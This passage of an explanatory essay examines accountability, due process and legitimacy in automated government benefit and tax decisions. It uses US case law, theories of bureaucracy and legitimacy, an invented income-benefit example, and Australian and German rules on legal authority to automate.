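# Accountability and evidence in automated government decision-making

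## What automated government decisions are and what public law asks of them

An automated decision is an official decision about a person that software makes or materially shapes. Tax offices, immigration departments and benefit agencies decide millions of cases a year, and more and more of them use software to decide who may have a visa, how much support a household gets, or who must pay money back. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, traces the appeal of automation to the size of these caseloads. In US social security cases, the average wait in 2017 was over 605 days, and 10,000 claimants died that year before their hearing. Outcomes also varied widely between human decision-makers, some of whom granted 3 percent of the claims before them and others 88 percent. Software is quicker and cheaper, and it treats like cases alike, but it also repeats any error in its instructions across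 similar cases.

Public law governs how the state may use its power over people, and it is much older than decision-making software. It requires an agency to hear people, give reasons and answer for what it does. How well those duties fit an automated decision depends partly on what the software is and where in the process it is used.

### Three kinds of software

A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote in advance. A statistical model estimates something about a person from patterns in data about other people. A risk score is such an estimate of how likely something is to be true of a person, such as that they have committed fraud. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) explains that one algorithm learns a pattern from past data and produces a second algorithm, which uses a new person's details to make a prediction. Nobody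 writes the second algorithm's formula by hand. A language model, the technology behind current chatbots, generates text, so an agency can use the same model to summarise a file, draft a letter or suggest an outcome.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. Glass-box systems are learned models that people can read, and black-box systems are those they can't. General-purpose systems are language models that answer, while agentic systems also act. The paper also reviews highly cited research. In 31 percent of the papers reviewed, researchers motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another, and in 41 percent they drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

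Rule-based systems are easier to inspect than other automated systems, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to understand, and that even a legible rule can discriminate. For example, a rule that denies benefits after six continuous months of unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave. In a much worse case, the MiDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data as evidence of illegal conduct and triggered a default finding against the person. Ng calls MiDAS an AI system, but the fault in this account was a rule that a person wrote. According to Ng, the system had a 93 percent error rate and falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015.

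Labels determine which systems the law covers. When New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, its members spent months unable to agree on a definition. Levy and colleagues report that the members asked whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. Under this report's definition, a spreadsheet can count if it materially shapes what happens to somebody.

### A case from intake to determination

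An invented income benefit makes the stages easier to follow. It has 100,000 recipients. Each receives $550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight:

payment = $550 − 0.5 × (earnings − $150), for earnings above $150

Someone who earns $400 therefore loses $125 and receives $425, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $1,250. If the agency pays too much, the recipient owes the difference, but the agency must waive the debt if recovering it would be unfair.

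Take a café worker who reports $150 of earnings and receives the full $550 payment. At intake, software records the report and collects other information, including a payroll record showing $400. Triage then sorts cases to decide which get closer attention before anyone decides them on the merits. A statistical model might give each report a risk score and send the highest-scoring ones to an officer. The software then makes a recommendation to raise a debt of $125, because the worker was entitled to only $425. The determination is the decision that fixes the person's right, benefit or liability. In this case, it is that the worker owes $125 and that recovering it would not be unfair.

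Each stage can use different software, and people can be involved at any stage. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a Florida system called ACCESS, which recommended eligibility and benefit amounts for eligibility workers to finalise. Other systems of that period terminated Medicaid or food stamps without a worker's involvement. Legal limits on automation often depend on whether a person makes the final decision, but the earlier stages can also cause harm. Triage takes no money from the café worker, but it determines who has to find old payslips, and a busy officer may find it hard to reject a recommendation already on the screen.

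### What the US inventory counts

The most detailed public count of government AI comes from the United States, where federal agencies must report their uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. About half of all the listed uses, 1,818, had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

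The growth figures are less reliable than the total. GovExec reports 56 agencies and a 105 percent increase from 2024, while Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), reports 41 agencies and a 69 percent increase. They use different totals for 2024, and Brookings says clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase.

The count of 445 includes some systems that do not decide things about people. Some of the high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs, for example, summarise clinical data, answer telephones or monitor a computer network for odd behaviour. The count also leaves out a great deal. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the federal inventory, and it does not cover state agencies, which run much of the American welfare system. For some uses of off-the-shelf products that are not high-impact, agencies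 need only certify that the uses exist, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The largest gap is probably plain rule-based software. The official definition of AI, reproduced in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, covers machine learning and "other forms of artificial intelligence", and an agency can easily conclude that a benefits calculator is neither. Many automated systems fall outside this definition, and MiDAS might have too, judging by Ng's description of its central rule.

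The high-impact label applies when an AI output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or otherwise significant effects. According to the federal personnel office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an output generally falls outside that phrase when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, although human oversight alone does not exempt a use. Agencies apply the test to themselves. Brookings matched uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 from the earlier risk categories, more than half of them because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. More than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. So although the inventory is good evidence that federal AI is widespread, it is a weak guide to how carefully agencies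 use it on individuals.

### Two ways of being heard

American law gives people two ways to be heard by an agency, and two old tax disputes from Denver show when each applies.

Denver paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it, lot by lot. The city invited written objections and promised to hear them. The owners filed many, including that individual lots had gained less than the city was charging for them. The council then met in a special session without telling the owners, resolved that nobody had objected to the apportionment, and confirmed it. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held the assessment void because the owners had a right to support their written objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal." The Court also held that the city could decide to pave the street, and draw up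 the district that would pay, without hearing the landowners, provided it heard them on the assessment.

Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Company v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an order by Colorado's tax boards to raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The Court ruled against an owner who had sued to stop the order. It reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in adopting it. Citron writes that constraints on rulemaking became the legitimate substitute for an individual hearing. The best-known constraint is notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's responses.

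The line looks easy to draw for the invented benefit. The café worker should be able to contest whether they earned $400 in a given fortnight, because that is a fact about one person. Setting the reduction at 50 cents or 60 is a question for the legislature or public rulemaking, and no recipient can demand a private hearing on it.

Public law also determines how much of a hearing a person gets. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. After a caseworker raised doubts, a supervisor sent the recipient a letter with reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payment stopped at once, and a full hearing was available only afterwards. The Court found this inadequate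 because a wrongly terminated recipient could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It required officials, before stopping welfare, to give notice detailing their reasons and let the recipient speak in person and confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial, have had no part in the determination under review, state reasons and point to the evidence.

Six years later the Court declined to extend all of this to disability benefits. George Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his health, and a state agency had obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It wrote to him with a tentative finding that his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied, and it stopped his benefits. A hearing before a judge within the agency was open to him only later. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*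 (1976) the justices set out three factors for deciding what procedure a person is due:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two (FindLaw, 2024). Eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so a wrongful cut was less likely to leave someone destitute. The evidence was mostly medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings in writing better than a welfare recipient can write a defence. Eldridge could also see the file and respond to it before payments ended. Recipients of the invented benefit have low incomes, as in *Goldberg*, but most disputes would be about payroll records, which are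 written evidence like the medical reports in Eldridge's case.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to see their file and to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The article binds EU bodies. National authorities have similar duties under general principles of EU law when they apply EU law, and under their own national law otherwise. Some other legal systems give less support to collective participation. Ng notes that administrative law in Britain and Australia concentrates on individual decisions, while American law also focuses strongly on rulemaking.

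### When code changes the rule

Citron argued in 2008 that automation breaks down this division of labour between making general policy and deciding individual cases. To automate a benefit, an agency has to turn the law into code, and programmers "routinely change the substance of rules" in the process. The altered rule then applies to everyone, as a regulation would, but no one has published it for comment. People encounter it only through the decision in their own case, where the hearing is supposed to be about their own facts. The system therefore does both in one step, without the safeguards that normally apply to either.

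A small programming choice can change how much the invented benefit pays. The law reduces payments for money *earned* in a fortnight. Suppose the payroll feed gives only the date on which an employer *paid* it, and a programmer uses that date. A recipient who steadily earns $300 a fortnight, but whose employer pays $600 every four weeks, should receive $475 each fortnight, or $950 over the four weeks. The code records no earnings in one fortnight and $600 in the next, so it pays $550 and then $325, a total of $875. The recipient loses $75 every four weeks, or $975 a year, because the $150 allowance for one of the two fortnights goes unused. If 10,000 recipients have the same pay pattern, the programmer's choice cuts their benefits by a total of $9.75 million a year, probably without the programmer noticing.

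A hearing might not catch this, because the recipient would bring payslips that matched the agency's figures and the dispute would look settled. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume the computer right, and that the systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each step. She also doubts that the *Mathews* factors can help. If an expert examination of the code costs $200,000, it looks absurd beside one person's $975 and cheap beside $9.75 million, and a court with one claimant in front of it will tend to make the first comparison. This is more a prediction about judges than a defect in the test. In *Mathews* the Court counted the cost of extra procedure across the whole programme, and the three factors don't prevent a court from counting the benefit in the same way.

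I would put one part of Citron's claim more cautiously.

Some rules, such as the reduction of 50 cents in the dollar, can be coded without changing them, so Citron's claim in her abstract that programmers "inevitably" alter rules is too strong. Problems arise when a rule has to be applied to whatever data the agency holds, or when it calls for judgment. A programmer can't code "unfair" in the waiver rule without deciding what it means, and an agency may be tempted to drop such a rule instead. Citron cites a report from Massachusetts that technology staff talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

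With a statistical model, the policy choice moves to what the model is built to predict. Santa Clara County in California built a tool that ranks homeless people for permanent housing by predicting who will become a high-cost user of public services in the next year. Levy and colleagues observe that choosing to predict cost is an ethical decision. It may be defensible, since high cost can go with high need, but it could lower the priority of young people who cost little now and may suffer more later. Retraining such a model can shift the policy again. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that an agency should owe the public a fresh procedure when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The hard part would be deciding which updates qualify.

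### Accountability

In 2007, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a legislature, an auditor or a superior. Publishing source code does not by itself meet this definition, because nobody has to defend the code and nothing happens if it is bad. Theorists of legitimacy disagree about whether accurate decisions would make up for a lack of accountability.

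Automation makes it easy to lose track of who made a decision. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", although, as Levy and colleagues point out, it had followed the rules people gave it. Decisions are even harder to trace when suppliers help build the system, and Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed who did the development. In the invented agency, the programmer who chose the payment date may work for a supplier, the officer who signs the determination may never have heard of the choice, and the minister may know only that the system went live on time. Each can truthfully say that the $75 was someone else's decision, unless the agency has settled beforehand which official must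 explain it, and to whom.

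## Whether accurate automation is enough for legitimate government

Suppose the agency in the invented benefit example corrects its pay-date error, and its software then makes fewer mistakes than its officers ever did. Recipients might still question whether governing them this way is legitimate. Political philosophers call a government legitimate if it has the right to rule, while sociologists call it legitimate if the people under it believe it has that right.

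Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the second meaning of legitimacy and argues that good performance does not secure legitimacy in that sense. Social media platforms let far more people publish, yet the public came to ask why a few firms should set the rules for speech. The comparison is limited because an agency acting under a statute starts with a claim to authority that no platform has. Public belief in a right to rule is also unreliable evidence that the right exists, since people may accept a system only because nobody has told them how it treats them. Most of the theories below are about the right to rule.

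### Impersonal rules and rule by nobody

Max Weber, the German sociologist, gave the classic account of bureaucratic authority in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He argued that people in a modern state obey an office and its rules, whereas they once obeyed a lord. A good official applies general rules to each case without anger or favour and keeps a written file. Weber thought this made bureaucracy more precise and predictable than older kinds of administration. Software seems to meet this standard perfectly. It has no personal ties and applies the same rule to everyone, so the café worker loses the same $125 as anyone else who earned $400.

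Weber's theory supports automation less than it seems to. In his view, officials' orders have authority because they follow rules made through a recognised procedure. Software that counts earnings by pay date is impersonal and consistent, but it follows a rule that no legislature enacted. Weber also worried that trained officials would know so much more than elected politicians that the politicians could not control them. Software that only its supplier understands makes that problem worse.

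The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" in *The Human Condition* (1958) and returned to the idea in *On Violence* (1970). Older political thinkers had identified tyranny with government that does not have to account for itself. Arendt argued that no single person makes the decision in an intricate system of offices, so citizens have nobody to question, and the system can be tyrannical even without a tyrant. It follows that greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because even a correct decision can be one that nobody will answer for.

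A defender of bureaucracy can reply that this is a fault of organisation, which a statute could fix by naming an official who answers for every determination. That would meet Arendt's objection only if the official could find out why the software produced a result and could change it. Otherwise the official would be blamed for decisions that no person had made.

### Three kinds of administrative justice

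Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, studied the US disability benefits programme in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) and found three models of what makes an official decision acceptable. Under bureaucratic rationality, a good system carries out the legislature's goals accurately and at reasonable cost, including the cost of errors and of preventing them. The professional treatment model is based on the doctor or social worker, who gets to know a client and uses judgment to help. The moral judgment model is based on the courtroom, where an impartial person hears arguments and decides what somebody deserves.

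Mashaw thought each model coherent and attractive, but an agency that gets more of one usually gets less of the others. An officer who spends longer on one client's circumstances has less time for other clients, and may reach a result that another officer would not have reached. For a mass disability programme, Mashaw put bureaucratic rationality first, and he wanted agencies to manage quality across all their cases instead of relying on courts to correct a few.

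Bureaucratic rationality is the model most favourable to automation, but even under this model an average error rate can mislead. The invented benefit involves 2.6 million payments a year (100,000 recipients, 26 fortnights). Suppose officers get 4 percent of them wrong, more or less at random, and software gets 1 percent wrong, so that errors fall from 104,000 to 26,000. But if one bad rule causes all the remaining errors, they could fall on the same 1,000 people every fortnight for a year. A manager can allow for this by counting a year of underpayment in one household as worse than 26 single errors in 26 households. Under the moral judgment model, the 1,000 people would still have a complaint however the manager weighted the errors, because each was entitled to the right amount and nobody heard their case.

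### Discretion moves to the designers

Mark Bovens, whose definition of accountability appeared earlier, and his colleague Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers had changed large agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, a caseworker meets the client and has room to decide. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the caseworker fills in a computer form that determines most of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff maintain it, answer questions from the public or deal with exceptions. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

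Automation preserves discretion but moves it to the people who design the system. They must decide which database counts as proof of income and what happens when two databases conflict. Bovens and Zouridis argued that constitutional controls had developed around the official who decides the individual case, so agencies and legislatures needed new controls over design. Citron's 2008 warning about programmers rewriting policy is based on the same observation about discretion.

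Their account best fits rule-based systems in high-volume agencies. The designer of a statistical model chooses what to predict and which data to use, but not the resulting formula. Part of the old discretion then belongs to nobody, so Arendt's problem reappears in the design of the model.

### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automation is that software can improve on human officials without being perfect. Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that officials tire, forget, favour evidence for what they already believe, and treat people differently by race and sex. Committees often make these tendencies worse. When software goes wrong, an agency may find it easier to fix one shared program than to change the habits of thousands of staff.

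They cite research estimating that algorithms could cut the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42 percent with no rise in crime, and that water-pollution inspectors could find up to 600 percent more violators. Both figures are projections of what would happen if agencies used algorithms to predict who will offend and to choose which plants to inspect. Whether the café worker earned $400 is a question about the past, and an algorithm's skill at forecasting is little evidence of how well it would answer such a question.

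Coglianese and Lai also argue that American law does not inherently bar automation. The *Mathews* test weighs the risk of error and the cost to government, and a more accurate, cheaper system would do well on both. When Congress delegates power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and a learning algorithm cannot run unless someone states its objective mathematically. They think this could make administration more accountable.

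But a precise objective may not be the one Congress chose. An engineer can give a model the exact and intelligible goal of minimising overpayments when the statute says to pay people what they are due. The forecast that courts will be deferential also holds only in part now. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. A court may still respect an agency's technical judgment about how to test a model, but it no longer defers to the agency's reading of the word "earned", whether that reading appears in a memo or in code. Even if the law allows an agency to automate a decision, that does not show that it should.

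Under this argument, agencies should automate only if they have adequate money and staff, a goal precise enough to state in mathematics, and plenty of data that match the people the system will judge. They should then show that the system beats the existing process. The benefit's 50-cent reduction easily meets these conditions, but the waiver for unfair debts does not, because its goal is not precise enough to state in mathematics.

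Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automation extends the rule of law and puts officials and citizens on more equal terms, whether or not the software is more accurate. They start from a theory of freedom on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that someone is kind and never does. A caseworker with discretion over a family's rent money has that kind of power, so the family has reason to flatter and fear them. Automation removes this power by taking away the caseworker's discretion.

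The obvious answer, from Bovens and Zouridis, is that the designer now has discretion over 100,000 people at once. Still, a designer who writes a general rule usually doesn't know whom it will affect, and can't make the café worker beg. This reduces personal domination but does nothing about domination by the agency as a whole, which can impose a bad rule on everybody without meeting any of them. Sparks and Jayaram also recognise another reading of their theory, on which people need good relationships with those who hold power over them as well as protection from them. On that reading, some human discretion is worth keeping.

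### Agencies that give away their expertise

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, ask why American agencies may exercise so much power when the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress. The usual defence of delegation is that the world is complicated and changes quickly, so Congress needs bodies that build up expertise and can adapt. An agency that hands its judgment to software it does not understand and cannot adjust loses the qualities that justified giving it power.

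Their main example comes from Arkansas. In 2016 the state's human services department stopped relying on nurses' visits to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead, hoping to save money. The system cut an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". Severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help to use the toilet. In federal court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded that they often lacked the expertise to detect the errors the claimants had found. The court stopped the state from using the algorithm.

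The Arkansas case is strong evidence against buying a system the agency cannot check, but weaker evidence against automation in general, because another agency could employ people who understand the system, test it against nurses' assessments and change it when it fails. Calo and Citron accept this and recommend that agencies choose technology that adds to their expertise and flexibility. They blame much of the turn to automation on hostile politics and tight budgets. Their argument also matters less when a decision needs no expertise. Subtracting half of $250 from $550, for example, takes no professional judgment, so an agency can automate it without undermining its reason to exist.

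### Citizens who cannot follow the decision

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, argued that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it. He used "algocracy", a word he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, for rule by systems that allow neither. Algorithms may reach better results than people do, and the better they perform, the more reason governments have to rely on them. Danaher worried that this reliance would leave people less able to take part in public decisions or understand them.

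The argument resembles an old objection to government by experts. Even if some people know better than others, that doesn't entitle them to rule, because the others can reasonably reject authority that rests on grounds they cannot assess. Danaher doubted that the remedies would be enough. If only a few specialists can review the algorithm, for example, everyone else is ruled by those specialists instead of by software.

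Coglianese and Lai answer the point about comprehension by observing that human decisions can be black boxes too. A claims officer may not know why one applicant seemed credible and another did not. That is a fair reply to a demand for complete transparency, but Danaher's objection rests on a much weaker requirement, which an officer can meet because an applicant can question the officer and dispute the answer in terms they both understand. His objection is also stronger for some automated systems than for others. A citizen can check the benefit formula by hand, but few could check a model that ranks 100,000 people for investigation.

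### Capability against accountability

Caputo places these disputes in a longer American history. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which new technology creates problems that only expert agencies can handle, and their expertise then makes them hard for courts, Congress and the public to check. He traces it through three periods. Railroads became too much for state legislatures and ordinary courts to regulate, so Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. The Depression brought mass programmes and a Social Security Administration that used punch cards to register 26 million workers in its first four months. In 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Then came computer models of pollution and nuclear risk. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens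 reportedly said during deliberations in *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that had judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Judges who could not assess an expert decision reviewed the procedure behind it instead, and the procedures accumulated. A recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number, and the agency processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. According to Caputo, this has made government less effective and harder to follow.

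Three periods are weak evidence for a general law, and the present crisis, as Caputo describes it, does not fit the pattern because no surge in government's abilities came before it. His more lasting contribution is to distinguish two kinds of what he calls scrutability. The first is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision. The second is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible. Publishing the benefit's source code might provide only the first, while putting the minister's name on every letter would provide only the second.

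### Trump v. Slaughter

Caputo reads recent U.S. Supreme Court cases as attempts to make government comprehensible by moving power to places the justices can see. His clearest example is *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), in which the Court held, six to three, that Congress cannot stop the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision overruled a 1935 precedent and probably exposes the heads of dozens of similar commissions to dismissal without cause. Caputo stresses the majority's argument that when one President controls the executive, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire."

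That argument is in the opinion, but he probably overstates it when he calls the reasoning "at bottom, an argument about comprehension". According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling rests on the text of Article II, which vests the executive power in a President, and on early American history and later precedent. The exception for the Federal Reserve also fits his reading badly. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Fed's governors, citing a "distinct historical tradition", even though monetary policy is not easy for voters to follow. His theory fits better with two 2025 cases in which the same Court sided with agencies, one on environmental reviews and one on a broad delegation from Congress, since simple hostility to agencies would not explain those rulings.

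The ruling weakens one support for Calo and Citron's argument. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that Congress had created such agencies to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge. The majority put presidential control first. If an agency's authority comes mainly from an elected President, it may govern badly after losing its expertise but still have the right to do so.

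The case has little direct effect on benefit decisions, because it concerned commissioners and does not cover state agencies. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the reasoning may also apply to civil servants' job protections and to the administrative law judges who hear claims within agencies. An appeal protects claimants less if the judge can be fired for ruling in their favor.

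Presidential control also leaves a large gap in accountability. If a federal agency ran the invented benefit, voters would know the President was responsible for it, but not that a programmer's use of pay dates was costing 10,000 people $975 a year. They would therefore have no reason to blame anybody. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing."

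### Whether AI could ease the trade-off

Caputo believes that AI could make complicated government easier to understand without making it simpler. A language model might use an applicant's own file to explain a refusal, or answer a congressional aide's questions about a huge rulemaking record. He bases practical proposals for records and audits on this hope. He says the hope would be refuted if the effort of checking rose as fast as the complexity of what is checked, in which case his plan would only add another layer of procedure.

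Auditing benefit software does cost less per payment as volume grows. A $200,000 audit comes to about 8 cents for each of the year's 2.6 million payments, and half that if the number of recipients doubles. But any shared program offers this saving on volume, and complexity is harder to deal with. Ten rules can interact in 45 pairs and 20 rules in 190, so an auditor who must check every pair has over four times the work when the rules double. AI could run the tests quickly, but someone would still have to decide the right answer for each pair, and that may be the expensive part where the statute is unclear.

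He has good reason to say that checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it, so long as people agree on what makes the answer right. They agree on this for the payment formula, but not for whether recovering a debt is unfair. His evidence that language models can explain benefit decisions is indirect, because the study he cites was about simplifying hospital discharge summaries. He also concedes that a model can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the result.

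AI helps least with establishing who is responsible for a decision. Caputo presents his ideas for participation and oversight as ways to understand what an agency decided and why, but a clear explanation of the pay-date rule would still not tell a recipient who chose it or who has the power to change it. Where a decision depends on values, he would have AI set out the options and leave the choice to democratic institutions. His claim is best treated as a hypothesis about costs, and it is more promising for routine benefit calculations than for the choices built into them.

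### What each theory requires

Few of these writers dealt with participation, responsibility and evidence together, so several entries below are inferences from their premises.

| Theory | Participation | Responsibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | The legislature enacts the rules | Officials stay within the powers of their office | Written files; like results for like facts |
| Arendt | Citizens can question those who govern them | A person answers for the decision and can change it | A record that lets this person explain it |
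| Mashaw: bureaucratic rationality | The legislature sets the goals | Managers answer for errors and costs | Facts accurate enough to justify the cost of finding them |
| Mashaw: professional treatment | The client works with the professional | The professional answers for the quality of judgment | A full picture of the person's needs |
| Mashaw: moral judgment | The person argues their own case | An impartial decision-maker | Facts that the person can see and contest |
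| Bovens and Zouridis | Outsiders can examine design choices | Designers answer for the rules in the code | A route for facts that the designers did not foresee |
| Coglianese and Lai | Public engagement when the stakes are high | Officials test and justify the system | Proof that it beats the existing process |
| Sparks and Jayaram | The public controls the general rules | No official has arbitrary power over a claimant | Facts that the rules specify in advance |
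| Calo and Citron | Agencies keep the safeguards that Congress and the courts set | The agency understands its system and can depart from it | Expert attention to the individual |
| Danaher | Citizens have a real part in the procedure | People keep control of the system | Reasons that ordinary citizens can follow |
| Caputo | The public can afford to understand and object | Outsiders can identify who is responsible | Visible assumptions and audited systems |

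The requirements conflict most over the override, an official's power to replace the system's result. Sparks and Jayaram have reason to distrust it because it puts the claimant back at the mercy of a particular person. Arendt's argument and two of Mashaw's models require it, since an official who cannot change a result can neither answer for it nor respond to what the claimant says. An agency therefore has to prevent arbitrary use of the override or, if it removes the override, give people another way to get a wrong result changed.

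## Deciding what may be automated and under what legal authority

An agency needs to know whether the law lets software make a decision before it can settle who may override it. The starting rule for Australian federal agencies is that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision under legislation itself, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts the country's federal bills. A program that only helps an official decide, for instance by doing a calculation or recommending an outcome, generally needs no such authority, as the government explains in Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) to a disability insurance bill. Other legal systems set different conditions, and they differ most over decisions that call for judgment.

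### Splitting one decision into parts

An agency can work out what it may automate in four steps:

1. Find the provision that gives the power to decide.
2. Identify who holds the power, and to whom they may delegate it.
3. Split the decision into calculation, fact-finding and evaluative judgment.
4. Ask whether the law allows software to do each part.

Suppose the statute behind the invented benefit gives its powers to the head of the agency, who may delegate them to officers. A computer is not an officer, so the agency needs a separate clause that allows it to automate decisions. It should also check which powers that clause covers, because authority to automate setting a payment does not include authority to automate waiving a debt.

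The income reduction is arithmetic. Once the agency knows that the café worker earned $400, the only correct payment is $425, and having an officer calculate it adds nothing. The agency's lawyers should still define "earned" before the calculation is programmed, so that the programmer doesn't have to guess what it means.

The statute reduces the payment according to what the worker earned, which is a question of fact. Software can fetch a payroll record as evidence of those earnings, but the record may combine two fortnights or belong to somebody with the same name. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) describes a much easier case, an imaginary law that gives a benefit to anyone whom a particular database lists as a citizen. The database entry is itself the legal test, so no other facts need to be established. Few benefits work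 like that, and where a record is only evidence, software can reasonably accept it if the worker agrees with it, but a person should look at it if the worker does not.

The waiver requires judgment because somebody has to decide whether recovering the debt would be unfair. Brennan and colleagues' harder example, their second imaginary law, also requires judgment. It gives the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, and nobody can determine who they are just by checking a database.

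Part of a judgment can still become a rule. The agency might decide that recovery is always unfair when its own coding error caused a debt of less than $200, and let software waive those debts. It would be much harder to define debts that are always fair to recover, because one good reason is enough to make recovery unfair, and the designers would have to rule out every possible reason, including those they never imagined. Software could therefore grant some waivers and pass all other cases to an officer, but it should not refuse any. The agency would lose a little money on automatically waived debts that an officer might have recovered.

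In Britain and Australia, an official with a discretion may follow a policy but must stay open to exceptions, which further limits this kind of coding. The New South Wales Ombudsman, whom Brennan and colleagues quote, concluded that a system which stops administrators exercising genuine discretion is inconsistent with the statute that granted the discretion, and that the system's outputs are unlawful. Better code cannot fix this, so the agency needs either a different statute or a person who can depart from the system's result.

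### Germany's ban on automated discretion

German law makes a similar distinction in its general rule. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

Section 35a's ban is narrower than it looks. In German law, discretion is a choice about what to do once a case meets the statutory conditions. A margin of judgment is leeway in deciding whether a case meets them, which courts review only lightly; the marking of state examinations is the standard example. Many vague statutory words leave no such leeway, because a court decides afresh whether they apply. The invented waiver is compulsory once recovery would be unfair, so the officer has no discretion, and a court might find that "unfair" leaves no margin of judgment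 either. In that case, section 35a would not prohibit automating the waiver, although nobody could program it reliably.

Section 35a also does not govern social benefits, which come under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. Section 31a does not ban automated discretion. It permits full automation if nothing in the case requires an official, and it obliges the authority to consider relevant facts the person provides that the automated procedure would miss. The café worker would probably gain more from this duty than from a ban on automated discretion, since the dispute concerns a payroll record. The weakness is that software usually also has to identify which cases need an official, and it can do so only if the worker has some way to flag the problem.

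### A computer's output as an official's decision

Australia has no general ban on automated decisions. Brennan and colleagues found that by 2024 its federal statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, many of them without safeguards. A typical example is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to be used for any purpose for which he or she may make decisions. A deeming clause then treats the program's decision as the department head's own. The decision is as valid, and as open to challenge, as if the department head had made it, even if he or she never considered the case.

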